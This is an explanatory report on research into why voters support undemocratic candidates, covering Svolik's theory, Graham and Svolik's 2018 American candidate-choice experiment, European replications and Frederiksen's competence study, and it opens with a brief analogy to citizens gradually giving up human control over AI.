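# Do voters trade democratic principles for party and policy gains, and would they trade away human control over AI?

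## What it means to trade democracy for something else

Most people who live in democracies tell pollsters that democracy is the best form of government, but many of them vote for politicians who weaken it. Political scientists often explain this as a trade. Voters value democracy, but they also value other things, and sometimes they have to choose between them when they vote.

A voter who wants both lower taxes and a free press may have to choose between them. One candidate promises to cut taxes and close the newspapers that attack the candidate's party, while the rival would raise taxes and leave the newspapers alone. Svolik (2019), in *Polarization versus Democracy*, uses the term "partisan interests" for the things a voter might get in exchange for democratic principles, from loyalty to a party or leader to views on migration or welfare. Krishnarajan's 2026 review, *Hvorfor stemmer vi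 på udemokratiske politikere?* ("Why do we vote for undemocratic politicians?"), concludes that most voters put party loyalty ahead of democratic principles when the two conflict.

Researchers ask a similar question about AI, because its gains may also come with a loss of control. A city that lets an AI system allocate housing might get faster and fairer decisions, but some years later its staff might be unable to explain a decision, correct it or go back to doing the work by hand. Human control over AI means the practical ability to understand, correct, overrule or withdraw AI decisions. Citizens could sincerely value this control and still give it up, a little at a time, for better service. This is one route to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.

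### Why elected leaders who weaken democracy still need votes

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines backsliding broadly, as the state-led weakening or removal of any institution that sustains an existing democracy. This covers both military coups and laws that restrict the press. Research on voters mostly concerns a narrower process, in which an elected government weakens elections, courts, the press or civil liberties step by step. Bermeo calls this executive aggrandizement, but many writers now simply call it democratic backsliding. Each step is an instance of undemocratic behaviour, meaning an act or proposal by a politician that weakens fair elections, checks on power or civil liberties. Examples include ignoring a court ruling and closing a hostile newspaper.

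The steps can look ordinary. In Turkey, voters or their elected representatives approved all of them. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and raised its share of the vote in 2007 and again in 2011. During those years, according to Bermeo, the government changed the penal code so that prosecutors could charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the body that disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

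A general can take power in a coup without voters' support. In Chile in February 1973, 73% of people surveyed in Santiago opposed a military government, but a coup installed one seven months later. Svolik points out that an elected leader who wants to undermine democracy has to win office first and then usually needs a legislative majority, because abolishing term limits or subordinating the courts takes legislation or a constitutional amendment. This also takes years, so the leader has to keep winning elections. Viktor Orbán had governed Hungary for two terms by the time Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom around the world, downgraded the country to "Partly Free" in 2019. Critics had complained loudly throughout, and Hungarians had had the chance to vote him out.

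Svolik attributed 88 of the 197 Freedom House downgrades between 1973 and 2018 to takeovers by elected leaders and 46 to military coups. Since the 2000s, such takeovers have made up about four in five democratic breakdowns. Some of the votes behind them are suspect, because a leader who controls the press and the electoral commission can inflate the result. Svolik judges that leaders such as Orbán and Erdoğan were popular even after allowing for that.

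### What people say about democracy

Voters in these countries expressed support for democracy in surveys, which don't support the obvious explanation that they never cared much for it. Throughout the 2000s, while Hugo Chávez was dismantling Venezuela's institutions, between 70% and 90% of Venezuelans agreed with statements such as that democracy may have problems but is the best system of government.

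Researchers have long doubted the value of such answers. In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) interviewed registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Five of their statements were general, such as that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy, and between 94.7% and 98.0% of respondents agreed with each. Ten more applied the same principles to particular cases, and agreement did not reach 90% on any of them in either town.

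In Tallahassee, 42.0% said a Black candidate should not be allowed to run for mayor. Majorities there and in Ann Arbor would have kept a legally elected Communist out of the mayor's office. Better-educated respondents supported democratic principles more, but even among the best educated, 75.8% in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee wanted only taxpayers to vote in city referendums on tax-funded projects. That restriction is hard to reconcile with an equal chance for every citizen.

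The percentages are out of date. Smith (2011) found that Americans had become considerably more willing to let Communists and opponents of religion speak in public. Prothro and Grigg also did not expect their respondents to act on their answers. A few months before the interviews, a Black candidate had actively campaigned for mayor of Tallahassee, and white residents had made no effort to stop the campaign. So survey answers can make people look either more or less democratic than their conduct.

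Another problem is that a person can recognise a particular act as wrong, say so, and still vote for the politician who does it. More specific questions would not solve this. Svolik raised the problem with the podcaster Justin Kempf in *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), using the example of gerrymandering, the drawing of district boundaries to favour one party. Almost all Americans say they dislike gerrymandering when asked directly, but politicians of both parties do it and their voters usually put up with it.

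A direct question attracts the socially approved answer, for one thing. More importantly, the answer costs nothing. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, put the point into a small model. With a single policy issue, a voter's payoff from a candidate is

−α(x − y)² − δM

where x is the policy the voter wants, y is the policy the candidate offers, and α is how much the voter cares about the issue. M is 0 for a candidate who respects democratic rules and 1 for a candidate who does not. The last term, δ, is the weight the voter puts on democracy.

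Suppose, as an invented example, that tax policy runs on a scale from 0 to 10, the voter stands at 8, α is 1 and δ is 10. A candidate who also stands at 8 but would close newspapers scores −10. A democratic rival at 6 scores −4 and gets the vote. If the rival stands at 4 instead, the rival's score drops to −16, and the voter chooses the candidate who would close newspapers. The voter is equally attached to democracy in both cases and would presumably give a pollster the same answer. Svolik therefore regards polarization as dangerous even in a country full of sincere democrats, because the further apart the candidates stand, the more voters must give up on policy to punish their own candidate.

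### How a candidate-choice experiment works

A candidate-choice experiment is a survey that attaches a cost to supporting democracy. It is a form of conjoint experiment, in which people compare whole packages of features instead of rating each feature separately. The researchers invent pairs of candidates, and a computer draws the candidates' features at random. The respondent picks one candidate, sees a new pair, picks again, and so on; in Graham and Svolik's American survey of 2018 each person made 16 choices. A sample pair from that survey looked roughly like this:

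| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race | 50, male, white | 40, female, white |
| Career | Business executive for 21 years | Lawyer for 8 years |
| Party | Republican | Democrat |
| Marijuana | Legal, with sales only in state-licensed shops | Illegal for everyone |
| School funding | More state aid for all districts | More state aid, with priority for poor districts |
| Other record | Sat on a subcommittee on legislative staff offices | Backed having fewer polling stations in areas that support Republicans |

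The last row matters most to the researchers. They describe the polling-station plan neutrally, without terms like "voter suppression", so that respondents decide for themselves whether it is a problem. They gave Candidate 1 dull committee work because a blank space would have drawn attention to the entry beside it.

A single choice reveals very little. Someone who picks Candidate 2 may like the school policy, dislike Republicans, or not have read the last row. But the computer assigns the undemocratic positions at random, so over thousands of choices the candidates who hold them are on average the same as the others in age, party, policy and everything else. If they win fewer votes, the undemocratic position is the cause. This method also spares people from having to admit to a pollster that they care less about a free press than about a tax cut.

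The experiments yield two easily confused measures. The democratic penalty is the drop in a candidate's vote share caused by undemocratic behaviour, other features being equal. Defection is voting against the candidate one would otherwise prefer because that candidate behaved undemocratically. Suppose that 60 out of 100 voters back the tax-cutting candidate, and that adding the plan to close newspapers reduces this to 51, which is still enough to win. The penalty is 9 percentage points. If nobody has moved the other way, 9 of the 60 original supporters, or 15%, have defected.

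An average penalty can also be misleading because it may include contests between two candidates of the same party, in which a voter can reject the undemocratic one without giving up much. In *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, Scoggins (2022) pooled the results of such experiments and found that respondents reliably punish undemocratic behaviour, but warned that the encouraging average hides an important subset of contests.

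### Why a voter might keep an undemocratic candidate

A vote for the candidate who would close newspapers doesn't show why the voter chose that candidate. The voter may care more about taxes than about the closures, may not regard the closures as undemocratic, or may think the other party would do worse. Only the first is fully a trade. Gidron, Margalit and colleagues divide the explanations differently in *Why masses support democratic backsliding*, testing five in Israel, including attachment to a particular leader and hostility between political camps. But the three explanations here lead to quite different expectations about what would change a voter's mind.

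A clear early example of people caring more about something else than democracy comes from Argentina. In March 1966 a Gallup survey asked Argentines whether it would be good or bad for the government to ban the Peronists, a party with a redistributive and pro-labour programme, from future elections. The best-educated respondents were the least likely to oppose the ban. More educated people generally support democracy more strongly, in Argentina as elsewhere, so Svolik, following the political theorist Robert Dahl, interprets the answers as self-interest, because better-off Argentines had the most to lose from a Peronist government.

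Svolik has also tried to check whether voters know what they are giving up. Before choosing between candidates, respondents rate how democratic a list of practices is. The practices supposedly happened in other countries, such as a prime minister proposing to prosecute a journalist who had alleged corruption. Later, one of the invented candidates proposes the same thing. A respondent who called it undemocratic but votes for that candidate has made the trade knowingly. Svolik told Kempf that most people fall into this group, though how many do not is an open question. In experiments in about 20 countries, Svolik has found hardly any group of voters that rewards undemocratic behaviour, and even the least committed are at worst indifferent to it.

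Still, some voters do miss democratic backsliding, because the changes are usually legal and the government can point to an election or a referendum that authorised them. In Ecuador under Rafael Correa, journalists became legally liable for information that was not "true, verified, opportune [and] contextualized", in the wording Bermeo quotes. A voter who didn't think about who would do the verifying could take that for a description of good journalism. Clayton, in a study of how citizens respond when their own party grabs power, suggests that politicians may get away with such moves because people are poor at seeing them coming. Asking voters afterwards does not settle whether they noticed, because people are good at finding respectable reasons for a choice they have already made, and many will say their candidate was the more democratic one all along.

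Fear of the other side is harder to study. A voter who expects the rival party to close more newspapers or rig the next election may back the rule-breaker as the lesser danger, and even feel that this protects democracy. Kempf gave the example of California, where voters approved a gerrymander by referendum in response to gerrymandering elsewhere. Kempf also noted that the usual experiment leaves little room for this motive, since it sets an undemocratic candidate against an opponent with a clean record. This helps isolate the trade between democracy and policy, but it is less like a real campaign, in which each side accuses the other of being the threat. The motive may still influence some responses, because the invented opponent carries a party label and a respondent who already fears that party may not believe the clean record.

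## The 2018 American experiment on undemocratic candidates

In their American survey, Graham and Svolik found that candidates who took an undemocratic position lost 11.7 percentage points of the vote on average. In the hypothetical contests that most resembled real elections, they lost only 3.5 points, and much of Graham and Svolik's pessimism about American voters comes from that figure. Both figures measure the same loss among the same respondents, and they differ because voters give up much more by changing sides in some contests than in others.

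### Who took part and what they chose between

Lucid, a company that finds survey respondents through many different websites, supplied the sample. In late August 2018, 3,038 people answered questions about their party, their policy views and democracy. One to three weeks later, 1,691 of them chose between candidates. Graham and Svolik (2019) explain in *Appendix* that they split the survey in two to make the opening questions less likely to influence the choices. They weighted the answers to match census figures, but weights can't correct for every way in which people who return for a second online survey differ from others.

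The candidates were running for a state legislature. Each had a party, an age, a career and other traits, along with a position on one economic issue (income tax or school funding) and one social issue (immigration or marijuana). Every issue had four possible positions, from very liberal to very conservative. On immigration, for example, the most liberal candidates wanted local police to give federal authorities no help, and the most conservative wanted them to search for illegal immigrants. Respondents had already rated all 16 positions from 0 to 100 in August, so the researchers knew how much each platform appealed to each person.

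Four of the 16 choices were between two candidates with clean records. In seven others, one candidate had taken an undemocratic position and the opponent had not. The main results come from comparing these two groups. In two more choices, one candidate either had been convicted of underpaying federal income tax or had reportedly had several extramarital affairs, which let the researchers measure how voters treat ordinary misconduct, for comparison. They used the last three for extra checks, such as contests without party labels.

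Candidates without an undemocratic entry had one of seven neutral entries instead. For instance, some candidates had proposed changes to the state's record-keeping laws, and others had served on its Board of Elections. None of these entries had a detectable effect on the vote, so it seems fair to treat them as if they had been left blank.

### The undemocratic positions

Each respondent saw each of the following positions once. The right-hand column gives the estimated loss of vote share, averaged over all kinds of contest.

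| What the candidate had said or supported | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The governor, from the candidate's own party, should prosecute journalists who accuse him of misconduct without revealing sources | 16.1 |
| The governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges whom the other party appointed | 14.1 |
| Fewer polling stations in areas that support the other party | between 10.6 and 14.1 |
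| A redistricting plan that gives the candidate's party 10 extra seats despite a decline in the polls | between 10.6 and 14.1 |
| The same plan with 2 extra seats | 10.6 |
| The governor should rule by executive order if the other party's legislators don't cooperate | 10.5 |
| The governor should ban rallies by far-left or far-right groups in the state capital | 10.2 |

Graham and Svolik wanted positions that a politician of either party might plausibly take, and they found real precedents for most of them. In Maryland in 2011, the Democratic governor, Martin O'Malley, used redistricting to try to take a congressional seat from the Republicans, although the Democrats' share of the state's House vote had dropped from 67% to 60% between 2008 and 2010. In Maine, the Republican governor, Paul LePage, refused to carry out an expansion of public health insurance that voters had approved in a referendum,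 and appealed when a court ordered him to.

The researchers knew of no recent American case as blatant as the proposal to prosecute journalists, and voters punished that proposal most. Gerrymandering is common, and the two-seat version was among the positions that lost candidates the fewest votes. Perhaps people put up with what they are used to, but the experiment did not test this.

Candidates lost more support for the tax conviction and the affairs than for the undemocratic positions. This reflects poorly on voters, but the result depends on which violations were tested. Graham and Svolik deliberately chose the small, mostly legal steps typical of democratic backsliding, and no single item in the table would end democracy in a state. A candidate who proposed cancelling the next election might have lost far more support.

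In August the vast majority of respondents had rated these same practices as undemocratic, so a failure to recognize them as such doesn't explain why the penalties were modest. The results barely changed when the researchers replaced their own labels with each respondent's rating of how undemocratic a practice was.

### What the 11.7 points measure

When neither candidate held an undemocratic position, each won half the vote on average. A candidate who held one won 38.3% against an opponent who did not, a drop of 11.7 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 13.5). In an otherwise tied race, the candidate would lose in a landslide, by about 38 to 62.

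Graham and Svolik conclude that Americans value democracy, "but not much". By their account, just over 10% of Americans care enough about democracy to vote against a candidate they would otherwise have favoured. But about half of the respondents would have voted for the opponent anyway. They had no support to withdraw, however strongly they felt, so the other 90% can't all be counted as not caring enough. The candidate's 11.7-point loss came from the 50% who would have backed the candidate, so it amounts to nearly a quarter of those supporters.

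The choice of base also affects the paper's figure for party loyalty. When a Democrat ran against a Republican and both had clean records, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate took an undemocratic position, 54.8% did. The drop is 8.3 percentage points, or 13.1% of the original 63.1%, and the paper's summary uses the 13.1% figure. The 8.3-point drop is the one comparable to the 11.7 figure for candidates in general, so respondents punished their own party's candidates less than they punished candidates in general. Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about a third of the voters who had crossed over from the other party, a much larger share than the 13.1% they lost among their own party's voters.

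### A worked example of the theory

The payoff formula in the previous section also implies which voters will defect. The example here is an illustration with invented numbers. Put the left-hand candidate at −d on a policy scale and the right-hand candidate at +d. A voter at x loses the squared distance to whichever candidate the voter picks. The right-hand candidate has behaved undemocratically, so anyone who picks that candidate loses a further δ. A voter therefore stays with the right-hand candidate only if

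(x + d)² − (x − d)² > δ

The left side simplifies to 4dx, so the condition becomes

x > δ/(4d)

If both candidates were democratic, everyone to the right of 0 would vote for the right-hand candidate. The defectors are the voters between 0 and δ/(4d), who lean only slightly right.

Suppose that voters are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and that δ is 0.2. If the candidates stand at −0.25 and 0.25, the cut-off is 0.2. The right-hand candidate keeps only the voters between 0.2 and 1, so their vote share falls from 50% to 40%. If the candidates instead stand at −0.5 and 0.5, the cut-off is 0.1 and the right-hand candidate gets 45%.

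As in the earlier tax example, nobody has come to care less about democracy. Switching to the democratic candidate just costs right-leaning voters more.

The penalty also shrinks if the candidates stay where they are and the voters move apart. In the even electorate, half the voters stand between −0.5 and 0.5. Imagine another in which only 10% of voters stand there, still at even intervals, and the rest divide equally between the two ends. The undemocratic candidate's share of the vote is then as follows:

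| Electorate | Candidates at −0.25 and 0.25 | Candidates at −0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters spread evenly | 40% | 45% |
| Few voters near the centre | 48% | 49% |

The penalty ranges from ten points to one, although every voter attaches the same weight to democracy in all four cases.

Real voters are less predictable than this, so Graham and Svolik add a random element to each voter's choice. This removes the sharp cut-off, and the people most likely to defect are those who narrowly prefer the undemocratic candidate. In the first case above, they would be at about 0.1. Enthusiastic supporters mostly stay, and opponents were already unlikely to vote for the candidate. In the survey, too, the defection rate was highest among people who only just favoured the candidate.

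The model adds up the gaps across issues. A voter who likes the Democrat's tax plan and the Republican's immigration policy has roughly equal reasons to vote for either, and so loses little by rejecting the one who breaks democratic rules. A voter who prefers the Republican on every issue loses more by rejecting an undemocratic Republican as more issues are added. So an electorate becomes more tolerant of undemocratic behaviour when people's opinions line up more closely by party, even if no opinion becomes more extreme.

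Svolik builds a general argument about polarization on this reasoning. Political scientists such as Seymour Martin Lipset in the 1950s and Robert Dahl in the 1970s also thought deep social divisions endangered democracy, but scholars of that period worried mainly about coups, revolutions and civil wars. Svolik worries that division makes it harder to vote a leader out. It also gives ambitious leaders a reason to deepen existing divisions. In Svolik's account, Chávez, Orbán and Erdoğan turned tensions that were fairly mild when they first won office into the main political conflicts. Supporters could then remove these leaders only by electing someone they detested.

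### Evidence on distance and party loyalty

The experiment tests this directly, because a computer chose the candidates' platforms at random. When the two candidates had the same policies, or differences that cancelled out, 15.9% of respondents defected from the undemocratic one. Far fewer defected when the candidates were as far apart as possible on both issues. The random assignment makes this good evidence that the distance itself makes respondents less likely to defect.

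Graham and Svolik also grouped the choices by how much better one platform suited the respondent than the other. They estimated that an undemocratic candidate would lose 12.9 points in an electorate made up only of people who saw little difference between the platforms, and 3.0 points in one made up only of people who saw a very large difference. They call the first group centrists and the second extremists. These names are slightly misleading, since a person with strong conservative views counts as a centrist when choosing between two equally conservative candidates. Because the platforms were random, all sorts of people were centrists in some of their choices and extremists in others, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects two different kinds of people. The estimate for extremists is very imprecise, with an interval from −4.1 to 11.1, so the paper's statement that centrists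 punish undemocratic candidates at four times the rate of extremists is only a rough guide.

Party loyalty had a similar effect. A majority of strong partisans chose their own party's undemocratic candidate over an opponent from the other party who held no undemocratic positions. People who identified with a party less strongly split about evenly. Independents who leaned towards a party were the only group with a party preference in which most people voted against their own side's undemocratic candidate.

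The experiment could not assign party loyalty at random, so strong partisans may simply care less about democracy. Svolik rejects this explanation because strong partisans score at least as high as moderates on standard survey questions about democracy. This evidence is slightly awkward because Svolik places little trust in those questions in the same article. However, Svolik told Kempf that people who rate democracy as more important also tend to punish undemocratic candidates more in the experiments, so the questions have some value.

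The researchers also estimated how much four factors counted in respondents' choices. Social policy had 32.8% of the combined weight, economic policy 27.1%, party 22.0% and democracy 18.1%. To avoid an undemocratic candidate, the typical respondent would accept an economic policy about half the length of the scale further from their ideal. Avoiding the undemocratic position mattered about 0.8 times as much as the candidate's party label, so the respondent would narrowly stay with their party if the candidates were otherwise the same.

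Candidates in real elections nearly always differ on more than democratic principles. By these estimates, a party label and an economic policy advantage of half the scale together outweigh an undemocratic position by more than two to one.

### Contests that resemble real elections

Many of the invented contests would look odd on an American ballot. The computer drew party and policy separately, so a Republican might want higher taxes on the rich and the free sale of marijuana while the Democratic opponent wanted the reverse. In other contests, both candidates belonged to the same party or had identical platforms. In about 55% of the choices, the two platforms suited the respondent almost equally well. These features meant that respondents gave up little in party or policy by switching candidates.

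Graham and Svolik therefore removed the least realistic contests in stages and measured the penalty again each time.

| Contests included | Loss (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7 | 10.0 to 13.5 |
| A Democrat against a Republican | 10.4 | 8.1 to 12.7 |
| As above, with different platforms | 7.3 | 4.3 to 10.4 |
| As above, with the Republican to the right of the Democrat on both issues | 3.5 | −2.6 to 9.5 |

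The paper labels these figures as the percentage of voters who defect, but in this report's terms each is a democratic penalty. Every row uses the same sample and the same list of undemocratic positions, and only the amount a respondent would have to give up changes. By the last row, the party and both policies usually favor the same candidate, so someone who votes against an undemocratic Republican is likely to lose their preferred party, tax plan and immigration policy.

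The 3.5 figure is much less certain than the 11.7 because each restriction leaves less data. Its interval runs from below zero to 9.5. That whole interval lies below the one for all contests, so the penalty very probably does shrink in realistic conditions, but how far is unclear. In a March 2019 draft, Graham and Svolik estimated the penalty at 5.5% in realistic contests and, again, about 11% overall.

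In the published conclusion they write that "only 3.5% of voters realistically punish violations of democratic principles". Like the larger figure, this one leaves out everyone who was already going to vote against the candidate, so it does not mean that 96.5% of Americans are indifferent to democracy. If an undemocratic candidate starts with about half the vote, losing 3.5 points means losing roughly 7% of supporters. That is still very few, and probably not enough to worry a party strategist.

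Even the most realistic of these contests took place in an online survey, and other researchers dispute how well such choices measure what voters would do. The same paper also analyzes a real election, held in Montana in 2017.

### Close races and safe seats

A penalty of 3.5 points can decide an election if the race is close. Each defector takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them changes by two votes. A loss of 3.46 points, the unrounded estimate, wipes out a lead of up to 6.9 points. A candidate on course to win by 52% to 48% would lose by about 48.5% to 51.5%, while one on course to win by 60% to 40% would still win with about 56.5% of the vote.

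In most American seats, the winner's lead is too large for the penalty to change the result. The winner's margin was below 6.9 points in only 5.1% of US House districts in 2016, and in 15.2% in 2018, a more competitive year. Graham and Svolik conclude that in the vast majority of districts the larger party's candidate could openly adopt one of the positions in their experiment and still win. The exact percentages depend on the uncertain estimate of a 3.5-point penalty. If the true penalty were 9.5 points, the top of the interval, leads of up to 19 points would be at risk, and many more districts would count as competitive. If it were zero, adopting such a position would not put any lead at risk.

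A large penalty does not solve the problem either. In the illustration with evenly spread voters and candidates at −0.25 and 0.25, shifting the whole electorate to the right, so that it runs from −0.6 to 1.4, gives the right-hand candidate 70% of the vote. Undemocratic behaviour still reduces that share by ten points, but the candidate wins with 60%.

These calculations count only supporters who switch to the other candidate, but some may stay at home instead. Respondents also said whether they would vote in each contest. In the 2019 draft, Graham and Svolik reported that the more strongly people preferred a candidate, the more likely they were to respond to undemocratic behaviour by abstaining rather than defecting. Each abstention adds to the penalty but narrows the candidate's lead by one vote, instead of the two lost through a defection, so a great many supporters would have to abstain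 to threaten a 20-point lead.

In a safe seat, the real contest is often the primary, in which a party's voters choose their candidate. A primary should be a better check on undemocratic candidates, because voters can reject one without helping the other party. In the experiment, undemocratic candidates lost 13.3 points against opponents from their own party and 10.4 points against opponents from the other party, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. But the 13.3 points is an average over all respondents, including supporters of the other party, who judged undemocratic candidates most harshly. Most states do not let those supporters vote in the candidate's primary, so the penalty in a real primary would probably be smaller.

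## Repeating the experiment in other countries

Americans who reject one major party's candidate usually have only the other major party to turn to, while Swedes and Poles have several other parties, some of which may have policies similar to those of the party they rejected. If Americans tolerate undemocratic candidates mainly because they have so few parties to choose from, Europeans should punish such candidates more.

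Across seven European countries, candidates lost an average of 7.8 percentage points for taking an undemocratic position, compared with 11.7 in the American survey. The two surveys used different lists of violations, so the gap between these figures means little, but small penalties are clearly not unique to the United States. The newer experiments also started a dispute about why so few voters abandon candidates who take such positions.

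### Seven European countries

Ipsos, a polling company, ran the European survey online in October and November 2021 for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Avramovska, Lutz and colleagues report in *Identity, Partisanship, Polarization* that the sample had 10,001 people, with 2,500 in Germany, 1,500 each in Poland, Spain and Ukraine, and about 1,000 each in Estonia, Serbia and Sweden. Every respondent chose one candidate from each of 20 pairs. They saw only each candidate's party, two policy positions and one further position that was either neutral or undemocratic.

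| Country | Loss for an undemocratic position (points) | Gain among voters who prefer the candidate's party (points) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | −10.0 | +21.5 | +11.5 |
| Poland | −9.2 | +29.1 | +19.9 |
| Serbia | −7.9 | +23.5 | +15.6 |
| Estonia | −7.8 | +23.7 | +15.9 |
| Germany | −7.5 | +22.9 | +15.4 |
| Ukraine | −7.1 | +25.1 | +18.0 |
| Spain | −5.9 | +27.6 | +21.7 |

A candidate who starts with half the vote and loses 7.8 points has lost about 16% of their supporters. In every country, belonging to the voter's preferred party was worth at least twice as much as a clean democratic record.

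Some policies also outweighed the penalty. In Estonia, a candidate who shared the voter's view on the rights of same-sex couples gained 17.8 points, more than twice the penalty. Agreement on immigration was worth 10.2 points in Germany and 14.2 in Sweden. Economic policy generally counted for less. The preferred mix of taxes and education spending gained German candidates 8.1 points, barely enough to cancel the penalty, and in most of the other countries it was not enough. Avramovska and colleagues conclude that voters are more willing to give up democratic principles for what they call identity issues than for money. They also found that voters did not always forgive the most for the issues that most divided their country, since people can care a great deal about an issue on which they mostly agree.

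The age of a democracy doesn't explain the ranking very well, since Spain comes below Ukraine and Serbia. Voters may even become less watchful over time. In *Support and Opposition to Undemocratic Politicians*, Frederiksen (2023) combined expert ratings of governments' conduct with approval polls from 43 countries. Undemocratic behaviour reduced a government's approval when democracy was young, but the effect faded as the country gained democratic experience. Frederiksen compared each country mainly with its own past, so Sweden's place at the top of the table doesn't contradict this. We can also learn little from the polls about the oldest democracies, because their governments seldom act undemocratically enough to test the public's reaction.

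### Which violations cost most

The penalties varied widely by violation, and often by country for the same violation.

| Undemocratic position | Average loss (points) | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged supporters to disrupt opponents' rallies violently | 12.2 | Ukraine, 10.6 | Sweden, 17.3 |
| Prosecute journalists who accuse the head of government or president of corruption | 10.0 | Spain, 3.0 | Poland, 18.2 |
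| Forbid Muslims to pray during breaks at work | 8.6 | Ukraine, 4.2 | Germany, 11.1 |
| Discipline judges who criticise the government | 8.2 | Ukraine, 2.8 | Poland, 14.1 |
| Direct infrastructure money to districts that voted for the party | 7.3 | Serbia, 5.1 | Sweden, 10.4 |
| Monitor political criticism on social media | 6.0 | Spain, 2.9 | Sweden, 8.1 |
| Ban foreign funding for critical non-governmental organisations | 5.6 | Poland, 4.1 | Estonia, 8.6 |
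| Pass laws without parliamentary debate if the opposition objects | 5.4 | Spain, 2.5 | Poland, 14.5 |
| Ban foreign funding for critical trade unions | 5.0 | Ukraine, 3.8 | Estonia, 6.4 |

Avramovska and colleagues group these positions into three kinds and report that voters protect fair elections most (9.8 points), ahead of civil liberties (7.1) and checks on the government (6.8). But only two positions fall under fair elections, the attacks on rallies and the partisan spending. Candidates lost 7.3 points for the spending, about the same as for the average attack on civil liberties. The higher figure for elections therefore comes from the attacks on rallies, and respondents may have been objecting to the violence rather than to unfair elections.

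Poles punished candidates for skipping parliamentary debate about six times as heavily as Spaniards did. Poland's governing party at the time, Law and Justice, had replaced judges who ruled against it and pushed laws through parliament on a fast track. If people simply got used to such conduct, Poles should have been lenient. Avramovska and colleagues suggest that years of argument over fast-track laws had taught Poles to recognise the problem. Opposition to the government may also have contributed, because people who objected to its methods would recognise them in an invented candidate.

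### Which voters punish least

The Polish average combines sharply different results for different parties. Law and Justice voters punished undemocratic candidates by only 3.4 points, the lowest figure for any main party in any of the countries. Supporters of the Swedish Greens had the highest, at 20.9. The differences between parties within a country were much larger than those between countries.

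The most lenient voters mostly supported parties of the nationalist or populist right, such as the Alternative for Germany, Vox in Spain and the Sweden Democrats. *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (Svolik, Avramovska and colleagues, 2023), an article based on the same survey, calls them the illiberal right. The far left did not show this pattern. Supporters of Sweden's Left Party punished undemocratic candidates by 13.4 points and those of Unidas Podemos in Spain by 7.2, both more than their country's average.

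Svolik and colleagues infer that these voters on the illiberal right care less about democracy in general, including fair elections, and not only about its liberal parts, such as minority rights. They punished the proposed ban on foreign money for non-governmental organisations at 11% of the mainstream rate, which partly supports the narrower explanation that they object only to the liberal parts. But they were also about half as severe as other voters towards a candidate who would steer infrastructure money to friendly districts, and about 30% less severe towards one who encouraged violence at rallies or wanted to prosecute journalists.

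Another possible explanation is that such voters just care more about their favourite issues. In Sweden, people on both sides of the immigration debate strongly preferred candidates who agreed with them, but those on the right still punished undemocratic behaviour less. This is good but not conclusive evidence against that explanation, because supporters of right-wing populist parties were also among the most loyal to their party. Loyal voters are less often nearly undecided between two candidates, so undemocratic behaviour changes their vote less often, even if they care about democracy as much as anyone else.

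As in Svolik's experiments elsewhere, no party's supporters rewarded undemocratic candidates overall. However, Avramovska and colleagues report that some parties' voters rewarded particular violations. For example, Spanish Socialist voters rewarded candidates for disciplining judges. These results come from small groups, because each country's sample is divided first by party and then by nine positions, so some could be due to chance.

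People who don't vote were also lenient in five of the countries. In Estonia, Germany, Poland and Sweden, they punished undemocratic candidates a third to half as much as mainstream voters did. The two accounts of the survey disagree somewhat about Spain, where Avramovska and colleagues put the non-voters' penalty at 0.5 points. In Serbia and Ukraine, non-voters were as severe as everyone else. Svolik and colleagues suggest that many non-voters there had given up on elections because they were unfair, whereas those in the other five countries had lost faith in democracy itself. When non-voters in those five countries do vote, they often choose the far right, so campaigns to raise turnout could bring in voters who are less inclined to punish undemocratic politicians.

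Voters in the political centre tended to punish undemocratic candidates most. For example, Swedes who wanted to admit EU citizens but only family members from elsewhere were more willing to abandon an undemocratic candidate who shared their view on immigration than Swedes with stricter or more open views were. Better-educated respondents and those more interested in politics also punished them more. Frederiksen combined five studies covering ten countries in *Young People Punish Undemocratic Behaviour Less Than Older People* (2023) and found that older voters punish such candidates more. People may become more protective of democracy as they age, or recent generations may be less attached to it. Surveys taken within a few years of each other can't easily separate the two explanations.

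### Competent candidates

Voters may also overlook undemocratic behaviour in a competent leader. To test this, Frederiksen ran an experiment in the autumn of 2020 with about 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Mexico and South Korea. The candidates were running for president or prime minister, and each had a party, policies, and a reputation for how well they handled the economy and fought corruption. Frederiksen combined the two parts of this reputation into a five-step scale from very incompetent to very competent.

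Half of the candidates had taken one of four undemocratic positions, such as saying that it was acceptable to harass journalists who did not reveal their sources, and the other half had said the opposite. This differs slightly from the American experiment, where the candidates who had not taken an undemocratic position had done something unremarkable. Respondents saw ten pairs of candidates and rated how likely they would be to vote for each, from 1 to 5.

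*Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?* (2022), where Frederiksen published the results, reports that it mostly does not. An undemocratic position lowered a candidate's rating by 0.15 on average, and the loss was about the same for competent and incompetent candidates, if anything slightly larger for the competent ones. By country, the loss was 0.20 in the United States, 0.17 in the United Kingdom, 0.16 in the Czech Republic, 0.14 in Mexico and only 0.06 in South Korea.

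Competence did not reduce the penalty for undemocratic behaviour, but it could outweigh it. Respondents rated a competent candidate 0.14 higher than an average one, which almost cancels the 0.15 lost for undemocratic behaviour. A very competent candidate gained 0.31. An average candidate who respects democratic rules had a rating of 2.72, while a very competent candidate who does not would score 2.72 + 0.31 − 0.15 = 2.88.

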